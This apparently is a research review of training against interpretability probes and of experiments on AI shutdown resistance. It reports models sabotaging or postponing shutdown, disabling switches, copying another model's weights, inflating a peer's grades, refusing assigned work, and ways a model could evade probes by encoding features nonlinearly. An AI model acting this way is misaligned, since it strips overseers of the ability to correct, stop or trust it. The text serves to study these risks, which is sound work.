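Penalising a concept wherever it appears inside a model can be a mistake. Fel and colleagues distinguish the concepts a model expresses in its activations or output from those it relies on to reach a decision. It is acceptable for a model that screens job applications to represent an applicant's gender, as long as this doesn't affect the applicant's score. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and rely on that recognition, without producing harmful text.

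One way to reduce a model's reliance on a concept is to penalise how much its decision changes when the activations h move along the concept's direction v. For a linear decision score s = w · h, the penalty is (w · v)². Suppose w = (0.5, 2) and v = (1, 0), so the first activation encodes gender. The penalty is 0.25, and changing w to (0, 2) reduces it to zero. The first activation still encodes gender, so a probe can still detect it.

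In one test, every training photograph of a waterbird had a water background and every photograph of a landbird had a land background, so a network could classify them by background alone. The network's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6 per cent. Various penalties for relying on the background raised this to between 93 and 97.7 per cent. With some penalties, the original probe still identified the background almost perfectly. The penalties that produced the highest classification accuracy reduced the probe's accuracy to near chance, because the network could also satisfy them by no longer representing the background.

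The distinction matters for the probe that gated the agents in the paired office tasks, which detects an agent's recognition that it lacks permission. Penalising that recognition might teach the agent either to respect prohibitions or to stop recognising them. Developers would do better to penalise the forbidden action and leave the recognition alone.

### The "most forbidden technique"

Many safety researchers oppose this line of work. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the best-known warning, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave in 2025, "The Most Forbidden Technique is training an AI using interpretability techniques." Mowshowitz wants developers to train on a system's outputs and keep the tools that read its internals for checking the result. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly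 selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. On this view, a developer who trains on the detector loses the only independent test of whether the training worked.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that the technique deserves research. All training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to exempt measures of a model's internals. Training also tends to find the easiest solution, so a probe only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn. Goodfire, where both Prasad's and Fel's teams work, goes further in *Intentional Design*, which compares using interpretability during training to watching the road ahead instead of the rear-view mirror. Goodfire's commercial interest in interpretability is relevant here too.

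Critics answer that companies will adopt any technique that seems to work unless somebody proves it harmful, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes a compromise in which a company could train on interpretability signals if it also published the model as it was before that training, and evaluators would test the earlier version. This would preserve a clean model for study, but wouldn't reveal what the later training had changed.

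Nanda worries that repeatedly refitting a probe pushes a model to become unreadable by any probe of that kind, whereas a new probe can probably still read a model that has evaded a frozen one. Libon and colleagues, however, found that their method worked because they refitted the probe, and that linear probes could still read the trained model.

Fel and colleagues showed in a small network that what Nanda worries about can happen. They repeatedly removed the direction that carried an unwanted feature while the network continued training. When they updated the direction every 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a linear probe could read. With updates every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe still read the feature almost perfectly and the network still used it.

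The network had stored the feature multiplied by an unrelated one. Suppose x is +1 for a forbidden action and −1 for a permitted one, and c is an unrelated feature that is equally often +1 or −1. If the network stores c and the product p = xc, both average zero whether or not the action is forbidden, so no weighted sum of them correlates with x. But a later layer can recover x by multiplying them, since pc = xc² = x.

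This has not appeared in the language models. Even after 400 updates, a nonlinear probe improved on a fresh linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, about the same as in a model trained without a harm penalty. But these models were small and the runs were short, and a leading laboratory would apply far more training. Mowshowitz's rule is right at least about the individual probe. Once developers have trained on its score, a low score is no longer good evidence of safety. As Nanda says, it is an empirical question whether the damage spreads to every other tool, and so far the damage has been less severe than critics feared.

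### Training on something else

Probes can also fail when nobody trains against them. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two models and retested them after routine updates. Compressing the weights lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9 per cent of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes that separate harmful requests from harmless lookalikes were the most stable. AUROC understated the damage. The general harmfulness probe's AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

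Most of the information that the original probes no longer detected was still in the network. Retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance. Realigning the activations, which required no new labels, fixed all 111 failures on which Duan tested it.

Larger changes to a model can do less damage to a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moved probes from four base models to versions trained to reason or to chat. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet no probe's AUROC fell by more than 0.011 on the main test set. This is partly because a fixed probe keeps roughly cos θ of the separation when the direction turns by θ, and cos 35° is 0.82. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of 8 to 10 AUROC points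 on the same set of prompts after one small model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore have to retest a probe after each round of fine-tuning.

A probe used only for monitoring can still influence training if developers act on its alarms. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares this to natural selection, because if developers discard every model the probe catches, any misbehaviour that remains is the kind it misses. Suppose a model goes through 20 stages of training, each with a 20 per cent chance of misbehaviour that the probe detects and a 1 per cent chance of lasting misbehaviour that it misses. If developers repeat any stage that sets off the probe, each accepted stage has a 1/80 chance of introducing hidden misbehaviour. After 20 stages, the chance that the model has some is 1 − (79/80)²⁰, or 22 per cent, even though it passed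 every check. This selection pressure is much weaker than a gradient, but it matters for laboratories that monitor reinforcement learning with probes and change the training when an alarm goes off.

### Outside attackers

Libon and colleagues tested their trained models against two attacks. One searches for a string of tokens that makes a model agree to a harmful request, and the other writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model. When Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment, the untrained Mistral scored 0.77 for harmfulness under the second attack on a separate set of requests. Training through a refitted probe reduced the score to 0.22, and training with the reward from a frozen copy reduced it to 0.02.

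These attacks weren't designed to evade the probes, and Libon and colleagues caution that attacks designed to defeat such defences have succeeded before. The scores also measure how the models behave, not whether a probe would catch an attack that worked. Anthropic's trial of its combined probe and classifier is better evidence about attackers, because testers tried to get past the defence. But the trial tested the combined defence against people seeking dangerous help, and provides little evidence about a model whose own training rewards evasion.

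### What a fresh probe can establish

The evidence that monitoring survives training comes mainly from fresh probes, which are fitted after training and tested on held-out examples. A high test score shows that the information can still be read on similar examples, but not that the model uses it or that the probe detects the intended property. When a fresh probe scored the words in one of Libon's harmless "bomb" recipes, it scored "bomb" highest. The probes Tsatsos tested similarly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

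A low score can also result from the data the probe was fitted on, rather than from the model learning to hide the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The probe could have learned either the true bit or the required answer, because the two are always the same with allies. But they are opposites with rivals, so a probe that learned the required answer would predict the wrong bit. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

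That second probe needed labelled examples of the model lying. Researchers can produce these in a game, but a company that suspects its agent of hiding violations may not have any. The fresh probes in the harmlessness and forbidden-file experiments avoided this problem by using text that the trained model had not written, such as existing answers or recordings of the original agent. Their results show that the trained model still distinguishes a violation when it processes one, but not whether the probes would catch a violation that the model chose to commit. Testing that requires new violations by the trained model, recorded independently of the probe, and the paired office tasks could supply them.

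## Will an agent leave its off switch alone?

An agent with an unfinished task has a reason to stay on. To test whether trained language models act on that reason, researchers since 2025 have given them a task, announced a shutdown partway through and recorded what happens. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 such trials on thirteen models.

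### A maths quiz with a shutdown notice

Each model worked at the command line of an isolated computer, where it had to solve a short list of easy maths problems. It ran the same command each time to get the next problem. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would shut the machine down. A model that allowed the shutdown could not reach the remaining problems. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model got past the shutdown mechanism and went on to later problems.

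*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's review of the evidence, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. Other models resisted much less. In the first runs, in July 2025, Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted.

Telling the model in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent with an instruction to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2 per cent when shutdown was given priority over any other instruction. At that rate, a company that stopped 1,000 such agents a day would still meet resistance from about 20 of them.

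In early tests, o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with an explicit one, according to *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025). Only those 7 cases show disobedience, because in the other 79 the model had not been told to allow shutdown.

Models were also consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, the text from the developer that a model receives before the user's message. This was unexpected because OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions in the system prompt above the user's. The team could not explain the effect when it first appeared. The highest rate of interference despite an explicit instruction was 97 per cent. Perez concludes that even a firm instruction is only one of the considerations that affect a model's behaviour.

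### A will to survive or a badly worded request?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda offered a less alarming explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The user has asked for solved problems and also for a shutdown that makes solving them impossible, so the model has to guess which request matters more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt the quiz and ran several versions of it 1,000 times each with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their measure of compliance was stricter than the original. The model had to request the next problem immediately, and even looking around the file system first counted as a failure.

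| Version of the quiz | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs each. In a small replication published by BlueDot, a training organisation, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with the original wording and in none of 100 with the clarified wording.

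Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation. In 89 per cent of the cases where the model failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. One reader objected that the instructions had never been very unclear, because a pupil whose teacher said to give up their pen if someone came for it during a quiz would not normally hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because players suspect a puzzle if a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early.

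Schlatter and colleagues accept much of this. They had not claimed that the models wanted to survive, and in their paper's title they attribute the resistance to incomplete tasks. But they found that some models resisted even when shutdown was given priority over everything else. They also argue that a long enough search can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, whereas they found the resistance on about their second attempt. Google DeepMind tried the clarified prompts from Schlatter and colleagues and confirmed that these worked less well than its own.

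The two teams therefore agree that the models were mostly trying to finish the quiz. That weakens the evidence for a survival drive, but not the argument that Soares and colleagues made in 2015, which requires only that the agent have a task that shutdown would interrupt. Rajamanoharan and Nanda themselves describe a risk of accidents, since nobody can write instructions that settle every conflict an agent might meet. Their perfect scores, with no failures in 1,000 runs, are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

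The remaining disagreement is about where the goal comes from. Nanda thinks a goal given in a prompt is fairly easy to control, because the same prompt can include an instruction to put obedience first. A goal built into a model by training would persist across prompts and might override that instruction. The quiz cannot test this, because both the task and the limit on it came from the prompt.

### Models that protect other models

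An agent can also interfere with another model's shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports an experiment by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They gave seven models jobs at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work or managing the server that held its weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown, and nobody asked the models to prevent it.

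All seven models acted to protect the other model from shutdown at significant rates. Some inflated its grades, and some disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a record of working well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. Some models also protected themselves more when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials with a peer present and 1 per cent without.

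Conflicting instructions do not explain this behaviour well, because these models did their task wrongly to prevent a shutdown, whereas in the maths quiz a shutdown stops the model from doing its task. Prompts that stress the importance of the goal are not an obvious cause either. Google DeepMind research from March 2026 traced much of the earlier scheming to such language and found almost none without it, but Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley team, told Kahn that her prompts contained no such language.

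The cause is still unknown. The researchers suggest role-play, imitation of human writing or safety training that has taught the models too broad an idea of harm. They also suggested "AI solidarity" in a remark quoted by Fortune (2026), but later evidence counts against it. When other researchers replaced the endangered model with a human employee who would lose their job, four models protected the human about as much. A rerun with five of the original models confirmed that they did more for trusted colleagues, but the size of the effect is less certain because Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points.

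### A button on the wall

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes the experiment closest to the robot arm. A language model with orders to patrol a room steered a robot dog around it, using the dog's camera. A large red button in the room was labelled as the dog's shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, the model could take one more action before the dog stopped.

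The agent acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with a physical robot dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate in simulation, but not to zero. With only ten physical trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the physical rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

The demonstration is better evidence about the button than about robots, because the button worked through software that the model could change. An emergency stop on a factory arm directly opens the motors' power circuit, and the same model could not have closed it again.

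### Newer models and signed requests

The widest evidence on models released since comes from Biyani and colleagues' tests of software agents. They took 50 recorded jobs from each of two coding benchmarks and 50 sessions by real developers, and inserted a shutdown request at various points. They then presented these histories to seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. Before answering, a model could ask a separate program to check the request's digital signature. Any answer that postponed or refused the shutdown, or carried on with the work, counted as a failure to stop.

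Failures were uncommon, at 0.8 per cent on one benchmark, 3.6 per cent on the other and 1.4 per cent in the developers' sessions. The table gives results for the second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2. The table's last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers planted a false shutdown notice in a file or query result, so stopping was a mistake.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted notice, no check |
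|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that can't check the signature on a stop request must either obey requests that might come from an attacker or risk ignoring its owner. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of those with signatures it could check. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be doubt about who sent the message, although the two sets of runs also differed in other ways, such as how many points in each job they covered.

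Doubt about whether a request is genuine does not explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the checking program had confirmed the signature. These failures made up about 0.9 per cent of all requests in those sessions. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because a finished repair had not yet been submitted. In another case, it treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry.

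These tests measure only whether an agent stops when asked. The researchers blocked the agents' commands on the benchmarks and put no switch in the environment, so the tests do not measure whether an agent would tamper with one. Two assessments of DeepSeek models did test tampering, and found much higher rates. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but did not control, found interference in 40 per cent of relevant cases without external safeguards and 12 per cent with them. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the newer V4.1 Flash, tested by the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI, disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests when it was only warned, and in 2 per cent when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. o3 showed the same pattern a year earlier.

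IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an OpenAI model that was doing ordinary work as a researcher's assistant when it read in a chat that an update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It then saved handover notes, warned the researcher, asked for a missing access key and, once it had the key, moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not class this as misalignment but said that such preparation could make other incidents worse. A simple count of "resistance" is too crude, because a good assistant would also warn its user about an interruption, and the moves that matter for safety are the ones the model considered and rejected.

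### What a switch within reach can reveal

In the tampering experiments, the researchers put the switch where the model could reach it, so the results show that some models will interfere when they can, but give little evidence of how often an agent would succeed against a well-protected switch. Protection may not be enough if software can reach the switch. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

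The settings were also artificial, and the models often recognised this. Concordia AI saw frequent signs that DeepSeek's model recognised its shutdown test as a test, and advises caution in interpreting the result. Recognition could raise or lower the rate, since a model might behave well because it is being tested or treat the notice as a puzzle. Biyani and colleagues reduced the problem by using real developers' sessions. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. They gave these sessions an average of 0.79 after the shutdown exchange, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, while the benchmark transcripts scored 0.95 or more.

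Rates differ so much between models and tests that no single figure describes how agents behave. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to stop in 2 to 9 per cent of Biyani's tests, depending on the setting, while Concordia's version tampered in 40 per cent of cases. Thorstad also urges caution about the maths quiz because it was one study of one task, nothing serious was at stake, and most of the disobedience came from Grok 4. Other groups have since found interference in other models and tasks, which partly weakens the first and last of these reasons. The point about stakes still holds, because none of the experiments shows how a model would act if staying on would cause a catastrophe.

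### What each camp infers

Advocates of physical limits would put the switch beyond the reach of any program that carries out the model's commands, so that it works even if the model disobeys. This is the most direct answer to the tampering results, but it doesn't stop any copy the agent may have running elsewhere, and it depends on people to use the switch. OpenAI's Control Room places the halt outside the model, but the agent that escaped in September 2026 kept running for two and a half hours after the alert.

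Others would train models to comply with shutdown requests. The fall from 39 to 2 per cent in the newer DeepSeek model shows that a plain instruction can already prevent most resistance, and training could make that instruction unnecessary. Requiring signed requests would prevent unauthorised people from shutting down a compliant agent. But a trained model may not comply with shutdown notices unlike those it saw in training, and the system-prompt result shows that models do not always prioritise instructions as their developers intended.

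Monitoring looks promising because many models wrote down what they were doing. In the Berkeley experiment, they wrote their plans on a scratch pad that they had been told nobody would read, and Song's main recommendation is to monitor such reasoning. But on the two coding benchmarks, only 17 and 29 per cent of failures were open refusals or postponements, so a monitor that looked only for those would miss most failures. The Berkeley experiment also raises a problem for companies that use one model to monitor another, because a model that inflates another model's grades to keep it running might also overlook its violations.

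The remaining researchers would change the agent's incentive to resist shutdown, either by making it uncertain about what people want, as in the off-switch game, or by making it neutral about when it is shut down, as Thornley proposes. The best support for this view comes from the maths quiz, where Gemini, o3 and o4-mini always complied once the answers were in and shutdown could no longer interfere with the task. Protection of other models fits this view less well, since an agent that doesn't care when it is shut down might still care when another agent is.

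### An experiment to separate them

No experiment so far has applied each remedy to the same model and then tested that model with a goal it learned in training. Commenters on the Google DeepMind post proposed replacing the prompted task with a trained one, and one of the company's researchers expected this to produce more resistance. Biyani and colleagues want to test models deliberately trained to have bad goals. They also want to put a shutdown mechanism inside the task, so that agents can try to prevent a shutdown request as well as ignore one.

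A test could combine these ideas. Researchers would train an open-weight model to complete as many software repairs as possible, then make three copies. They would leave one unchanged, train one to obey stop requests, and train one to be neutral about when it stops. All three would do the same jobs, drawn from real developers' sessions, and receive clear, signed stop requests. A decoy switch would be within their reach, and the real one would be on a separate power circuit. A probe and a text monitor would record every run without intervening.

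The decisive tests would use situations left out of the extra training, such as a new kind of shutdown notice, the shutdown of another agent, or a chance to talk the operator out of a shutdown.

| Remedy | What its advocates should expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch out of reach | The real switch works on all three copies | Work continues on another machine after the power is off |
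| Compliance training | The obedient copy also stops in new situations | It obeys only requests like those in training |
| Monitoring | Both monitors flag interference before it happens | Copies interfere without an alarm |
| Changed incentive | The neutral copy leaves the decoy alone without any training in obedience | It interferes as often as the copy with no further training |

The untrained copy would test the conflicting-instructions explanation. If it always stops when the request is clear, even though its training rewarded only finished repairs, then better wording solves more of the problem than most of the theory suggests. If it carries on despite a clear request, ambiguity cannot be the reason. The test would need many runs, because a copy that never interferes in 3,000 runs could still have a true interference rate of about 0.1 per cent.
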